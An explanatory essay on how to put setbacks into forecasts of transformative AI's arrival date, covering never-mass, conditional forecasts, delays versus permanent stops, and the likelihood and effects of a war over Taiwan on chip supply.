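# Setbacks that would delay AI by decades without preventing it: how to put them into a forecast

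## What a forecast of AI's arrival date contains

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all economically valuable work, or that changes the world on a comparable scale. Forecasters try to estimate when it will arrive because the date determines how long researchers have to make such systems safe and how long governments have to prepare. Their estimates run from next year to the next century, and most forecasters now assign probabilities to a range of dates.

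Many of these forecasts extrapolate trends within the field, such as the growth of computing power or the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. Events outside the field could break those trends. For instance, a war could destroy the factories that make the most advanced chips, and replacing them could take years. A setback is an event like this, which interrupts or slows progress for a limited time. It delays AI, and it may or may not also make AI less likely ever to arrive. Forecasters need a few terms from probability to keep these two effects separate.

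### Dates, the tail and the never-mass

A date distribution is a forecast that spreads probability over possible arrival dates instead of naming one year. For any date, it gives the chance that AI will have arrived by then. The median is the date by which that chance reaches 50%, and the 90th percentile is the date by which it reaches 90%. The tail is the late part of the distribution, where arrival is possible but decades away.

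A forecaster may also give some probability to transformative AI never existing. This probability is called the never-mass. It is not attached to any date, so it is not part of the tail, however long the tail is.

AI either arrives on some date or never arrives, so the probabilities of all the dates plus the probability of never must add to 100%. For example, a forecaster might give 60% to the years before 2040, 35% to later dates and 5% to never. The forecaster then learns of a danger that could delay AI by twenty years, and takes 10 points away from the years before 2040. If the danger can only delay AI, those points move to the later dates, which rise to 45%, and the probability of never stays at 5%.

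The never-mass is also why forecasters quote medians and rarely averages. *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline*, a note on the forum LessWrong, points out that any probability of never, however small, leaves the average arrival time undefined, because "never" has no number of years to put into the sum. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI at about the human level.) One way round this is to average only over the cases in which AI does arrive. The median is still defined as long as the never-mass stays below 50%.

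### A baseline that can be worked out by hand

The arrival rate is the chance per year that AI arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. The baseline for the calculations that follow assumes a constant arrival rate of 10% a year from the end of 2026, with no setbacks and no never-mass. The rate applies continuously, so the chance that AI has not arrived after *t* years is e^(−0.1*t*).

That formula gives a median of 6.9 years, which falls in late 2033. Each decade multiplies the probability that AI has not yet arrived by about 0.37, leaving 37% after ten years, 14% after twenty and 5% after thirty. The last column below shows the same baseline for a forecaster who assigns 5% to AI never arriving and spreads the other 95% over the dates.

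| By the end of | AI has arrived (baseline) | AI has not arrived (baseline) | AI has arrived (with a 5% never-mass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 63% | 37% | 60% |
| 2046 | 86% | 14% | 82% |
| 2056 | 95% | 5% | 90% |

Setting aside 5% for AI never arriving moves the median only from 6.9 years to 7.5, but it moves the 90th percentile from the start of 2050 to the middle of 2056. This second forecaster gives about a 10% chance that AI will not have arrived by the end of 2056, split roughly evenly between arriving later and never arriving.

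The phrase "given that it has not arrived yet" is easy to skip over. Seen from the end of 2026, the baseline puts the chance that AI arrives during the calendar year 2045 at only 1.6%, because it will probably have come earlier. In a world that reached 2045 without AI, the chance for that same year would be 9.5%. (It falls a little short of 10% because the rate acts on a remainder that shrinks as the year goes on.)

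The baseline is an illustration, not a prediction of when AI will arrive, and was chosen because anyone can check it with a pocket calculator. Its median happens to lie among the published ones. For example, the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), gave a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 for AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The baseline's shape is cruder than that of published forecasts, because its probability density is highest at the start and falls from there, whereas a typical published distribution rises to a peak some years ahead and then falls slowly.

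Another reason a constant rate is a simplification is that nobody knows the rate. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, treats the rate as uncertain and revises it after failures. It starts from the inputs to AI research (years of effort, number of researchers, computing power) and from the fact that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. In the "beta-geometric" distributions it uses, every year without success lowers the estimated rate. If a forecaster's first guess of 10% carried as much weight as ten years of observation, ten further years without AI would cut it to 5%. The baseline keeps the rate fixed, so its tail is thinner than that of a forecast revised in this way.

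### A published distribution and its last 20%

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, updated its forecasts for what it calls the Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, which is a lower bar than transformative AI. Brendan Halstead, a forecaster in the group, gave a 60% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030 and an 80% chance that it would arrive by January 2035.

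Halstead reached these numbers by adjusting the output of the group's model, which had produced 70% and nearly 90% for the same two dates. Halstead judged those figures too confident, partly because of "unknown unknowns", and moved about ten percentage points from the period before 2035 to the remainder.

That remainder is 20%, and the two percentages do not show how much of it is for AI arriving late and how much is for AI never arriving. A chart in the same update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), partly separates the two by giving the dates by which each of the three forecasters' chances reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

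| Forecaster (Automated Coder, August 2026) | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Halstead's 90th percentile is January 2050, so half of the last 20% falls between 2035 and 2050. The final 10% isn't divided between later arrival and no arrival at all. It could be nine points of later arrival and one of never, or the reverse, and either split would fit every number in the chart.

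The same figures allow a rough calculation of the arrival rate that Halstead's distribution implies. Between January 2030 and January 2035, the chance that the Automated Coder has not arrived falls from 40% to 20%, which corresponds to a rate of about 14% a year. It halves again by 2050, from 20% to 10%, but this takes fifteen years, so the rate is under 5% a year, a third of what it was. A forecaster would produce this pattern if they expected to suspect, after a long wait, that the task was harder than it looked. They would also produce it if they kept a few percentage points for never, since those points make up a growing share of the remaining probability. The chart alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

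Kokotajlo and Lifland work from the same model and nearly the same evidence. Their medians in the table are just over two years apart, but their 90th percentiles are forty years apart. Trends in the data constrain the middle of each distribution, while the tail depends much more on what each forecaster thinks could go wrong, with the model or with the world.

In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander puts 25% beyond 2045, without dividing it between late arrival and no arrival. Alexander's reasons concern the chance of being wrong: a residual worry about being "fundamentally wrong about everything", a habit of expecting that nothing dramatic happens, and respect for clever people who think AI will take that long. They do not include wars or depressions.

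The August figures are already out of date as forecasts. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by the spring, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 by August. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a stronger milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at some point in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". At that milestone, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The August distribution is still a good example of how a date distribution works, but it is no longer the group's current view.

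### Why the distribution should be wide

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on existential risk, argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that nearly everyone should hold a wide distribution over AI's arrival date. His first reason is that well-informed people from different fields disagree by decades, and a narrow forecast would assign very little probability to some of them seeing the matter more clearly than the forecaster does. His second is that the experts' own distributions are wide, including those of people with a reputation for certainty.

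Ord's main example is Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Kokotajlo put 28% of the probability in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Summarising this forecast as "four years" would mislead most listeners, who would take it to mean "three to five". Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its aims were hostile and that doubles the pace of science and technology. Its median is 2038, and its middle 80% runs from 3 to 100 years away.

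Evidence from 2026 both weakens and supports this argument. Some of the wide distributions that Ord collects date from 2022 and 2023, when there was less evidence, and Kokotajlo's August interval for the Automated Coder was only a little over three years wide. Much of that narrowing may come from the easier milestone, and some from the group's assumption, adopted that month, that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. But in the autumn the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-times speed-up, and admitted that even their boldest August distribution had given this less than a 4% chance. An interval that looked well supported in August had missed something large by November, this time in the direction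 of faster progress.

The disagreement has not ended either. Karthik Tadepalli, who had largely confirmed METR's findings, objects in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that they concern the automation of AI research and do not cover the next step, from superhuman AI researchers to AI that matches experts at everything. People with long timelines think that step will be slow because it needs data from outside AI research. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), welcomes the shorter forecasts but still puts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%. As long as informed people differ this much, Ord's case for a wide range of dates holds, though it is harder to say how much of that range should lie decades out. Ord's essay does not separate its late dates from the possibility that AI never arrives.

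### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A conditional forecast applies only if a stated assumption holds, such as "no major disruption". An unconditional forecast covers every case, so it has to include possible disruptions and their probabilities. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, for example, users can give one date distribution for reaching Mars if SpaceX reaches orbit and another if it does not. Weighting each distribution by the probability of its condition and adding the results gives an unconditional forecast. Halstead's forecast of a 60% chance of AI by January 2030 is conditional, because it assumes development at full technical speed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of something slowing development, and that the chance of AI by that date would then be only 30%. The unconditional chance is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30%, or 54%. The two forecasts are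 consistent, but anyone who reads the 60% as unconditional will expect AI too soon.

Three setbacks could open a gap of this kind and keep it open for years: a war over Taiwan that destroys leading-edge chip production, a long financial depression that deprives AI companies of investment, and a public or regulatory backlash severe enough to halt development. Ord includes versions of all three, without probabilities, when describing the world that transformative AI would enter if it did not arrive before 2035. By then a bubble may have burst and brought down the overextended early leaders, China may have invaded Taiwan, and double-digit unemployment may have hardened public attitudes toward AI. For each setback, an unconditional forecast needs estimates of how likely it is to begin in any given year and how long it would delay AI.

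## How to tell a delay from a permanent stop

A forecaster who identifies a threat to AI progress first has to decide whether it is a delay, which belongs in the tail, or a permanent stop, which belongs in the never-mass. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) offer a useful test in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. Most of their essay concerns 2043, which is so close that a delay of a few years could decide the outcome. For 2100, they argue that a war, pandemic or depression would matter only if it left a "durable inability to produce, or lack of interest in, transformative AGI", because development could halt for decades and still leave time for AI to arrive by then.

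Whether an event delays AI or stops it permanently depends on what remains afterward, not on how terrible the event was. As long as somebody can build AI and wants to, the arrival rate stays above zero, and even a low rate makes AI likely to arrive eventually. At 1% a year, AI has a 63% chance of arriving within a century and a 99% chance within five centuries. An event raises the probability that AI never arrives only if it keeps the rate at or very close to zero, everywhere and permanently.

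The wording fits bans poorly, because a country that outlaws AI may still have the ability to build it and many people who want to. It also doesn't specify how long "durable" is.

### Choosing a cut-off date

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could leave the word vague because their question ended in 2100. Anything that held AI back until then affected their answer the same way, whether it lasted eighty years or forever. A forecaster who asks whether AI will ever arrive has no end date, so the difference between a long delay and a permanent stop changes the answer.

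Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish between how long a collapse of civilisation lasts and whether people can recover from it, since a collapse could last for centuries and still end. They argue that calling a collapse permanent requires evidence about why recovery would stay out of reach, and that failure to recover by a particular date is not enough. By this standard, a 500-year delay would not count as a permanent stop because of its length alone.

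For most practical purposes, a delay of several centuries might as well be permanent. A government planning its chip policy would do nothing differently on learning that AI will arrive in 2540, and nobody has any basis for estimating an arrival rate for the twenty-sixth century. Someone weighing the whole future of humanity would care a great deal about the difference, though. The forecaster should therefore choose a cut-off date that suits the forecast's purpose, state it, and count any later arrival as never.

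The exact cut-off date does not matter much, because delays fall into two groups with a wide gap between them. Interruptions usually last years or decades if industrial society survives, but rebuilding takes much longer if it does not. Florian Jehn's literature review, *how long until recovery after collapse*, puts the time from a pre-industrial society to a rich modern one at about 500 years. A cut-off of 2200 falls in the gap between the two groups. At the baseline arrival rate of 10% a year, a total halt lasting a century from the end of 2026 would leave less than 0.1% of the probability of arrival after 2200, while a 500-year halt would leave all of it there. A cut-off of 2100 would be too early, because a fifty-year ban that began in 2050 would count as a permanent stop.

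### The five questions

To apply the rule to a particular event, a forecaster can ask:

1. Does the knowledge of how to build AI survive, or can people recover it?
2. Can they rebuild the factories, the power supply and the skilled workforce?
3. Does the motive to build return?
4. Can any capable country or firm carry on meanwhile?
5. If governments ban the building of AI, does something keep the ban in force for good?

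A single obstacle is enough to stop AI permanently if it lasts and binds everyone. If one capable country can carry on, the obstacle only delays AI, whatever it does to other countries.

Knowledge is hard to destroy. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that making it impossible in practice for a country to go back to nuclear weapons would require dismantling a whole system of materials, skills, meanings and institutions, and letting tacit knowledge, the know-how that no manual records, fade. Most setbacks damage only part of such a system. Papers, code and the weights of openly released AI models exist in many copies. The tacit skill needed to run an advanced chip plant is more fragile, because only engineers at a handful of firms have it, but rich countries can train new engineers.

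The motive to develop a technology can be missing for a very long time and then return. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas's essay on holding technology back, lists inventions that came decades or centuries later than they could have. The flying shuttle appeared in 1733, after people had been weaving for some five thousand years. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, may have been delayed by decades because an older approach already had the attention and funding.

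Maas also lists projects that governments gave up altogether, including nuclear-powered aircraft and a 10-gigaton bomb. The list is probably too short, since projects that nobody built leave few records. But the abandoned projects tended to have uncertain payoffs, no profitable uses along the way and a single institution in charge, and Maas finds these features weak or absent in AI. Most of the thirty-odd national nuclear weapons programmes also ended without a bomb, but other countries succeeded in building one.

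A ban is the most likely way for people to stop AI on purpose. The LessWrong post *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* points out that regulation almost ended nuclear plant construction in the United States from the late 1970s, without a catastrophe or a police state. It concludes that ordinary institutions could stop AI too. But most of the historical evidence comes from worldwide pauses of about fifty years. The post treats this evidence as useful for judging a pause of a hundred years, but much weaker for judging one of a thousand.

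AI may also be harder to hold back than nuclear power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, notes that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level has been falling about threefold each year. Inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips. If the trend continued for ten years, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 59,000, so a task that had needed 100,000 chips would need one or two. *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* disputes that the trend would continue, because a long pause would send money and talent elsewhere and slow the improvement. That seems right for the first years of a strict ban, but even slower improvement would gradually weaken the ban. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI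 if they do not act soon.

One reply to the LessWrong post counters that cheap autonomous drones could police large areas and let governments enforce bans that no past state could have kept up. This is the most plausible route to a permanent ban, and a forecaster should give it some probability. But the ban would last only if the surveillance system survived every change of government in every country capable of developing AI.

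### Five events put to the test

| Event | Knowledge survives | Industry can return | Motive returns | Others carry on | Ban lasts for good | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction of Taiwan's chip plants | yes | **yes** | yes | yes, with fewer chips | no ban | delay |
| Ten-year depression | yes | yes | **yes** | partly | no ban | delay |
| National ban | yes | yes | yes | **yes** | no | delay |
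| Large nuclear war | probably | **depends on what survives** | probably | depends on what survives | no ban | split |
| Human extinction | **no** | no | no | no | no ban | permanent stop |

The answer in bold decides each case.

Whether losing Taiwan's chip production would delay AI or stop it permanently depends on whether other countries can make the chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect that production would move to Samsung, Intel and the plants that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC runs elsewhere, such as in Arizona. This would take years, because those plants have no spare capacity and engineers need time to adapt a chip's design to a new production process. They give no reason to think the loss would be permanent.

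A depression takes away funding but leaves laboratories and knowledge intact. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report that US patent applications fell by more than 40% in the Great Depression and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s. Inventors still produced plenty in the 1930s, so the patent count probably exaggerates the loss, but the effects of a slump can outlast it by decades. Even so, the motive to fund invention returned. A depression would stop AI permanently only if investors everywhere lost interest for good, and cheap computing would keep giving them a reason to come back.

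A national ban fails to stop AI because other countries keep building it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country that halts its AI development and a rival six months behind that continues. The rival takes twelve months to catch up, longer than its original lag, because about four-fifths of its initial progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. The world's most advanced AI then starts improving again, at the rival's pace. The twelve-month figure depends on assumptions borrowed from a scenario, but any rival that keeps working will catch up eventually.

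If every capable country joins the ban, whether AI is delayed or permanently stopped depends on whether the ban lasts. Gan describes a plan from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. This plan is a delay by design, and the pause might not last the full five years. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer it lasts, the less time a cheating country needs to reach the level where development stopped. In the main example from Gan's model, the gains from cooperating cover the cost of deterring cheats for just under nineteen months, or for almost thirty-two if monitoring costs half as much. If a treaty breaks down this way, AI development resumes and the ban has only delayed it.

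Human extinction is the only one of the five events that counts as a permanent stop without further argument, because nobody would be left to know how to build AI, to want it or to do the work. If transformative AI causes the extinction, though, AI has already arrived, so the event should not count toward the probability that AI never arrives. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that a disaster that kills billions is not extinction. A forecaster needs a separate reason to think that it would kill every surviving group.

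### Splitting a nuclear war

A large nuclear war could delay AI or stop it permanently, depending on how much industry survived. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think losing thousands of AI experts around San Francisco and London would plausibly set progress back by years. If even one industrial region escaped, people there could rebuild the chip industry, perhaps over decades, and the war would be a delay.

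If industrial society collapsed everywhere, the survivors would have to industrialise again. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimated how long this might take in a draft from 2019 and 2020, posted later with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. Rodriguez roughly guessed that farming societies need 10,000 years to industrialise, and estimated that surviving tools, books and institutions would make the second attempt 3 to 90 times faster, which gives 100 to 3,700 years. If the first industrial revolution came unusually early by luck, the range becomes 1,000 to 33,000 years.

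The survivors would probably have that long. Rodriguez put the natural risk of human extinction at less than 1 in 870,000 a year, which makes the chance of eventual recovery between 97% and 99.99%. But at 1 in 14,000 a year, the highest rate consistent with the evidence on our own species, the chance of recovery in the slow case could be as low as 32%. Rodriguez has since become more pessimistic, mainly because extreme climate change might make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers.

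Jehn estimates that survivors would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500, to go from hunting and gathering to a modern economy. Jehn is unsure whether they would get there, because industrialisation has started from scratch only once and we have used up much of the easily reached coal and metal.

A forecaster has to separate the possible results of a large nuclear war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that industry survives somewhere in 85% of such wars, that it disappears everywhere but people survive in 14%, and that humanity dies out in 1%. If the forecast counts anything after 2200 as never, nearly all of the 14% counts as a permanent stop because recovery would come too late, and the total chance of a permanent stop is about 15%. If there is no cut-off, and survivors have a 97% chance of eventually rebuilding industry, only 0.4 of those 14 percentage points count as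 a permanent stop, and the total is about 1.4%. The definition alone makes a tenfold difference, so two forecasters who disagree about nuclear war should compare cut-off dates before they compare evidence.

### The three numbers to estimate

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated a thousand years of collapse and recovery in different possible futures. The inputs for each future included a yearly chance of disaster of at most 0.5% and, where collapse was possible, a recovery time of 20 to 100 years. They chose these values to fit the story of each future, not from observations. Every collapse in their model ends in recovery, so a forecast of AI also needs the chance that a setback becomes permanent. The forecaster should estimate that chance for each kind of setback, along with how often it happens and how long the delay lasts.

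The setback rate is the chance per year that the setback begins, given that AI has not yet arrived. Published forecasts usually give the chance by some date, which must be converted to a yearly rate. For instance, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median forecast in a group of about thirty was a 2% chance that nuclear war would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Spread evenly over 28 years, this is about 0.07% a year.

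The delay length is how much later AI arrives because of the setback, and it should be a range, such as low, middle and high values. It can differ greatly from the length of the interruption. A national ban might last twenty years but delay the world's first transformative AI by one or two years, while a war that ended within months could hold up chip production for years.

The chance that a setback becomes permanent is the probability that, once it happens, AI never arrives or does not arrive before the cut-off date. For the loss of Taiwan's chip plants, this probability is close to zero but not zero, because a long delay leaves more time for some other disaster to end AI development.

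The delay range should cover only the cases in which AI still arrives before the cut-off. If the cut-off is 2200 and a forecaster's high value for the delay from nuclear war is 500 years, delays that long already count towards the chance of a permanent stop, so including them in the delay range would count them twice.

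## War over Taiwan: how likely it is and how long it would set AI back

Taiwan is a self-governing island that China claims as its territory. The chip manufacturer TSMC is based in Taiwan and does most of its production there. According to *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (Kumar, 2026), TSMC makes more than half of the world's chips and more than 90% of the advanced ones. A war could cut off the supply of new computing power to every leading AI developer at once.

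China could attack Taiwan by invasion or by blockade. An invasion would probably wreck chip plants. A blockade would stop ships from reaching the island to force political concessions, and could leave the plants intact. The forecast needs a separate rate for each, because a blockade is more likely and chip production would recover from it faster.

### Invasion

In March 2026, US intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed timetable for taking control of it, though China insists on unification by 2049 (ODNI, 2026). The agencies also think Chinese officials recognise that a landing would be extremely difficult and could well fail.

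By October, US officials thought an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). An anti-corruption purge has left only two of the seven members of China's Central Military Commission active. Beijing also wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election brings in a friendlier government. If the Democratic Progressive Party, which champions Taiwan's separate identity, wins a fourth term, the officials think China may increasingly consider using force from 2028 onward.

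None of these officials gave a probability, but users of the forecasting site Metaculus have. By mid-November 2025, 886 of them had answered *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022). They gave a 0.4% chance of an invasion in the remaining weeks of 2025, which is about 3% a year, and a 10% chance before 2028, which is about 5% a year. The yearly figures come from the formula 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*), where *P* is the chance over *n* years.

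Users of Manifold, a site where people bet play money, were more worried. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post criticizing AI forecasts for leaving out such a war, quotes Manifold's odds as 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. Counted from the start of 2026, both work out to 11% or 12% a year. The post's writer thought the 22% a little high and had bet accordingly.

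Expert surveys seem to contradict each other. *Will the U.S. go to war over Taiwan?* (Kavanagh, 2025) surveyed 51 US-based specialists, and about 85% called an invasion within five years unlikely or very unlikely. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 447 strategists and foresight experts from 72 countries, and 70% believed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 50% two years earlier.

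The longer period and the broader group explain some of the difference. The 70% is also the share of respondents who agreed with the statement, not a probability. If every respondent had put the chance at 55%, all of them might have agreed, and the survey would have shown 100%.

Individual warnings deserve even less weight. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024) reviewed a decade of forecasts and found that none started from a base rate or used a statistical model. A former US national security adviser warned in 2021 that China could invade Taiwan within two years, and in 2023 he again said it could happen within two years. An American general had a gut feeling that the United States would be at war with China in 2025.

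A reasonable estimate is 1% for 2027 and 3% a year from 2028, with a range of 1% to 6%. The Metaculus figure of 5% is a year old and covers a period that US officials now consider safer than they did then. The election will probably raise or lower the later rate, so a forecaster should revise it in 2028.

### Blockade

A blockade might begin with the Chinese coast guard boarding and seizing ships bound for Taiwan, as in the wargame that CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran 26 times and presents in *Report Launch*. Experts have long thought a blockade more likely than an invasion. In a 2022 survey of 64 China specialists that von Sydow cites, 52% thought China likely to use force short of invasion within ten years, and only 8% thought an invasion likely. Lin, Hart and colleagues found the same ranking among US and Taiwanese experts asked about the next five years.

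Published forecasts differ widely. The 90 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan before the following* (2023) gave a 40% chance before 2030 and 70% before 2035, both of which imply about 12% a year. In November 2025, the consensus in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 1% chance that China would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island within six months, or about 2% a year.

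| Event | Forecast | Date | Chance | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion before 2028 | casens, on Metaculus | Nov 2025 | 10% | 5% |
| Invasion by the end of 2027 | Manifold | about the start of 2026 | 22% | 12% |
| Invasion before 2030 | Manifold | about the start of 2026 | 37% | 11% |
| Blockade before 2030 | Metaculus | Nov 2025 | 40% | 12% |
| Blockade before 2035 | Metaculus | Nov 2025 | 70% | 12% |
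| Invasion, blockade or attack within six months | RAND Forecasting Initiative | Nov 2025 | 1% | 2% |

RAND's question covers more kinds of attack than the blockade question, yet it produced a rate six times lower. Some of that gap is probably real, because forecasters can believe that the next six months are safe and the 2030s are dangerous. But the blockade question has about a tenth as many forecasters as the invasion question, and forecasts on questions that get little attention can become outdated.

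Neither the reassuring intelligence assessments nor forecasts of a "crisis" help much here. The unclassified analysis of March 2026 covers only invasion, as the Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, points out. Experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations gave a cross-strait crisis at least a 50% chance in 2026, but a crisis can pass without stopping chip shipments.

For blockades, 5% a year with a range of 2% to 12% is a fair summary of evidence this poor.

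### A single rate for lost chip production

An invasion or blockade of Taiwan would matter for AI if it cut off most of the island's advanced chips for a year or more. My guess is that nine in ten invasions would do this, but only one in four blockades, since many blockades would end within months. The rate of such losses from 2028 is then 0.9 × 3% + 0.25 × 5%, or about 4% a year, and the low and high values give a range of roughly 1% to 8%. The same calculation gives about 2% for 2027. At 4% a year, the chance of at least one such loss in ten years is about a third.

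This rate may depend on AI itself. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (2025) that Chinese leaders would have a reason to cut off the United States' chip supply if they came to believe it was about to gain a decisive lead in AI. That reason would weaken as plants outside Taiwan took over more of the work, so it would be strongest in the next few years.

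The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* gives reason to doubt that China would go to war to obtain chips. Chinese regulators are considering whether to stop firms such as Huawei from using foreign chip plants, including TSMC's, which would be an odd policy for a government that planned to seize those plants. But the policy is consistent with a different motive, denying chips to the United States. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves expect political considerations to matter most. A forecaster who accepts their argument should somewhat raise the estimated rate of war in the years just before AI seems likely to arrive.

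### What Taiwan supplies

Besides making AI processors, Taiwan does the advanced packaging they need, which joins processors and memory into one unit. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick reported in August 2025 that TSMC's first advanced plant in Arizona had begun making 4-nanometre chips, the type used in Nvidia's AI processors, but that the chips had to be sent to Taiwan before customers could use them. An attack on Taiwan at that time would therefore have held up the Arizona chips too.

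Other suppliers are concentrated on the island too. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform depends on 150 partners in Taiwan, and AMD's rival Helios system on several Taiwanese packaging and server companies.

TSMC finished building its second Arizona plant in 2025, as the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) notes, and has committed more than $100 billion to further plants, packaging and research there. President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the expansion will come soon enough, partly because workers and water are in short supply. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect no meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030.

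Outside China, only Samsung and Intel could take over TSMC's work. Samsung made some of Nvidia's graphics chips until a few years ago, so the switch is possible. But if TSMC makes over 90% of advanced chips, all other companies together make less than a tenth, and existing customers already use much of that. In the first year of a war, AI companies could expect perhaps a tenth of their former supply.

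### How production could stop

Bombing would do the most lasting damage. China might hit Taiwan's chip plants, deliberately or by accident, and the United States might destroy them to keep China from using them. A US Army journal has published a proposal to do this, according to Kumar. Rebuilding would require new buildings, machines and supply contracts.

The plants could also survive but be unable to make chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and Kumar cites reports that ASML can switch them off remotely. The United States has also considered evacuating TSMC's engineers. Production could resume after a settlement if the machines and engineers were still available, but idle equipment deteriorates and engineers who have emigrated may not return.

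A blockade would disrupt chipmaking by cutting off supplies. TSMC needs lithography machines from the Netherlands and Japan, speciality chemicals from Japan, raw materials from several countries and design software from the United States, Europe and South Korea. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that the plants cannot run if any of these is missing. Taiwan also imports much of its energy. But if the blockade ended after a few months, the same staff could restart the same machines.

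Pham and Scholten's argument also applies to a successful occupation. China would hold the buildings but could not get Dutch machines or Japanese chemicals if those countries imposed sanctions. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that surviving chip plants could instead be used in negotiations. The United States might, for example, relax its export controls on China as part of a settlement that kept Taiwanese chips flowing. This would delay AI only slightly and might speed up Chinese developers.

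### What would remain

A war would stop new chips from arriving, but the many chips already in data centres would keep working. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier.

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs around 4 × 10^14 operations a second in a large training run. At that speed, about 29,000 chips can perform 10^26 operations in a hundred days. xAI's Colossus data centre opened in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s. Companies could therefore keep training models like those of 2026 for as long as the hardware lasted. But they also need large numbers of chips for experiments, and many more to serve customers.

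The chips that serve customers give companies a reserve for research. A company that used a quarter of its chips for research could double its research computing by switching another quarter from serving customers. Governments could also pool the chips of several companies. These gains would come only once, and they would slowly shrink as hardware failed.

It is uncertain whether the United States or China would come out ahead. *Taiwan war timelines* expects Chinese chip plants to survive a war that is not mainly about AI, while the United States would keep its larger stock of chips and whatever Intel and TSMC's Arizona plants could make. Chinese chips are less competitive, so the United States might keep its lead for some time. For forecasting when AI arrives, it is enough that one of the two countries keeps developing it.

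### How long rebuilding would take

Sanders, who expects the loss of TSMC to cost a handful of years, has listed what would have to happen before production returned to its former level:

1. Nvidia bids for capacity at Samsung.
2. Samsung works out which of its existing contracts it can escape.
3. Engineers from both companies redesign the chips to suit Samsung's manufacturing process.
4. Samsung makes the masks, which carry the pattern for each layer of a chip, and starts production.
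5. Engineers fix early faults and raise the yield, the share of chips that work.
6. Samsung and others build new plants to serve TSMC's former customers, until Nvidia gets back the volume it had before.

Companies can do everything up to the fifth step with existing plants, and this might take a year or two. They would get a limited number of chips, because TSMC's other customers would want the same capacity. When Sanders wrote the list in 2023, Apple would probably have outbid Nvidia. Nvidia has since become much richer, but Sanders also foresaw that if AI chips already filled Samsung's plants when TSMC went down, Nvidia would have no spare capacity to buy.

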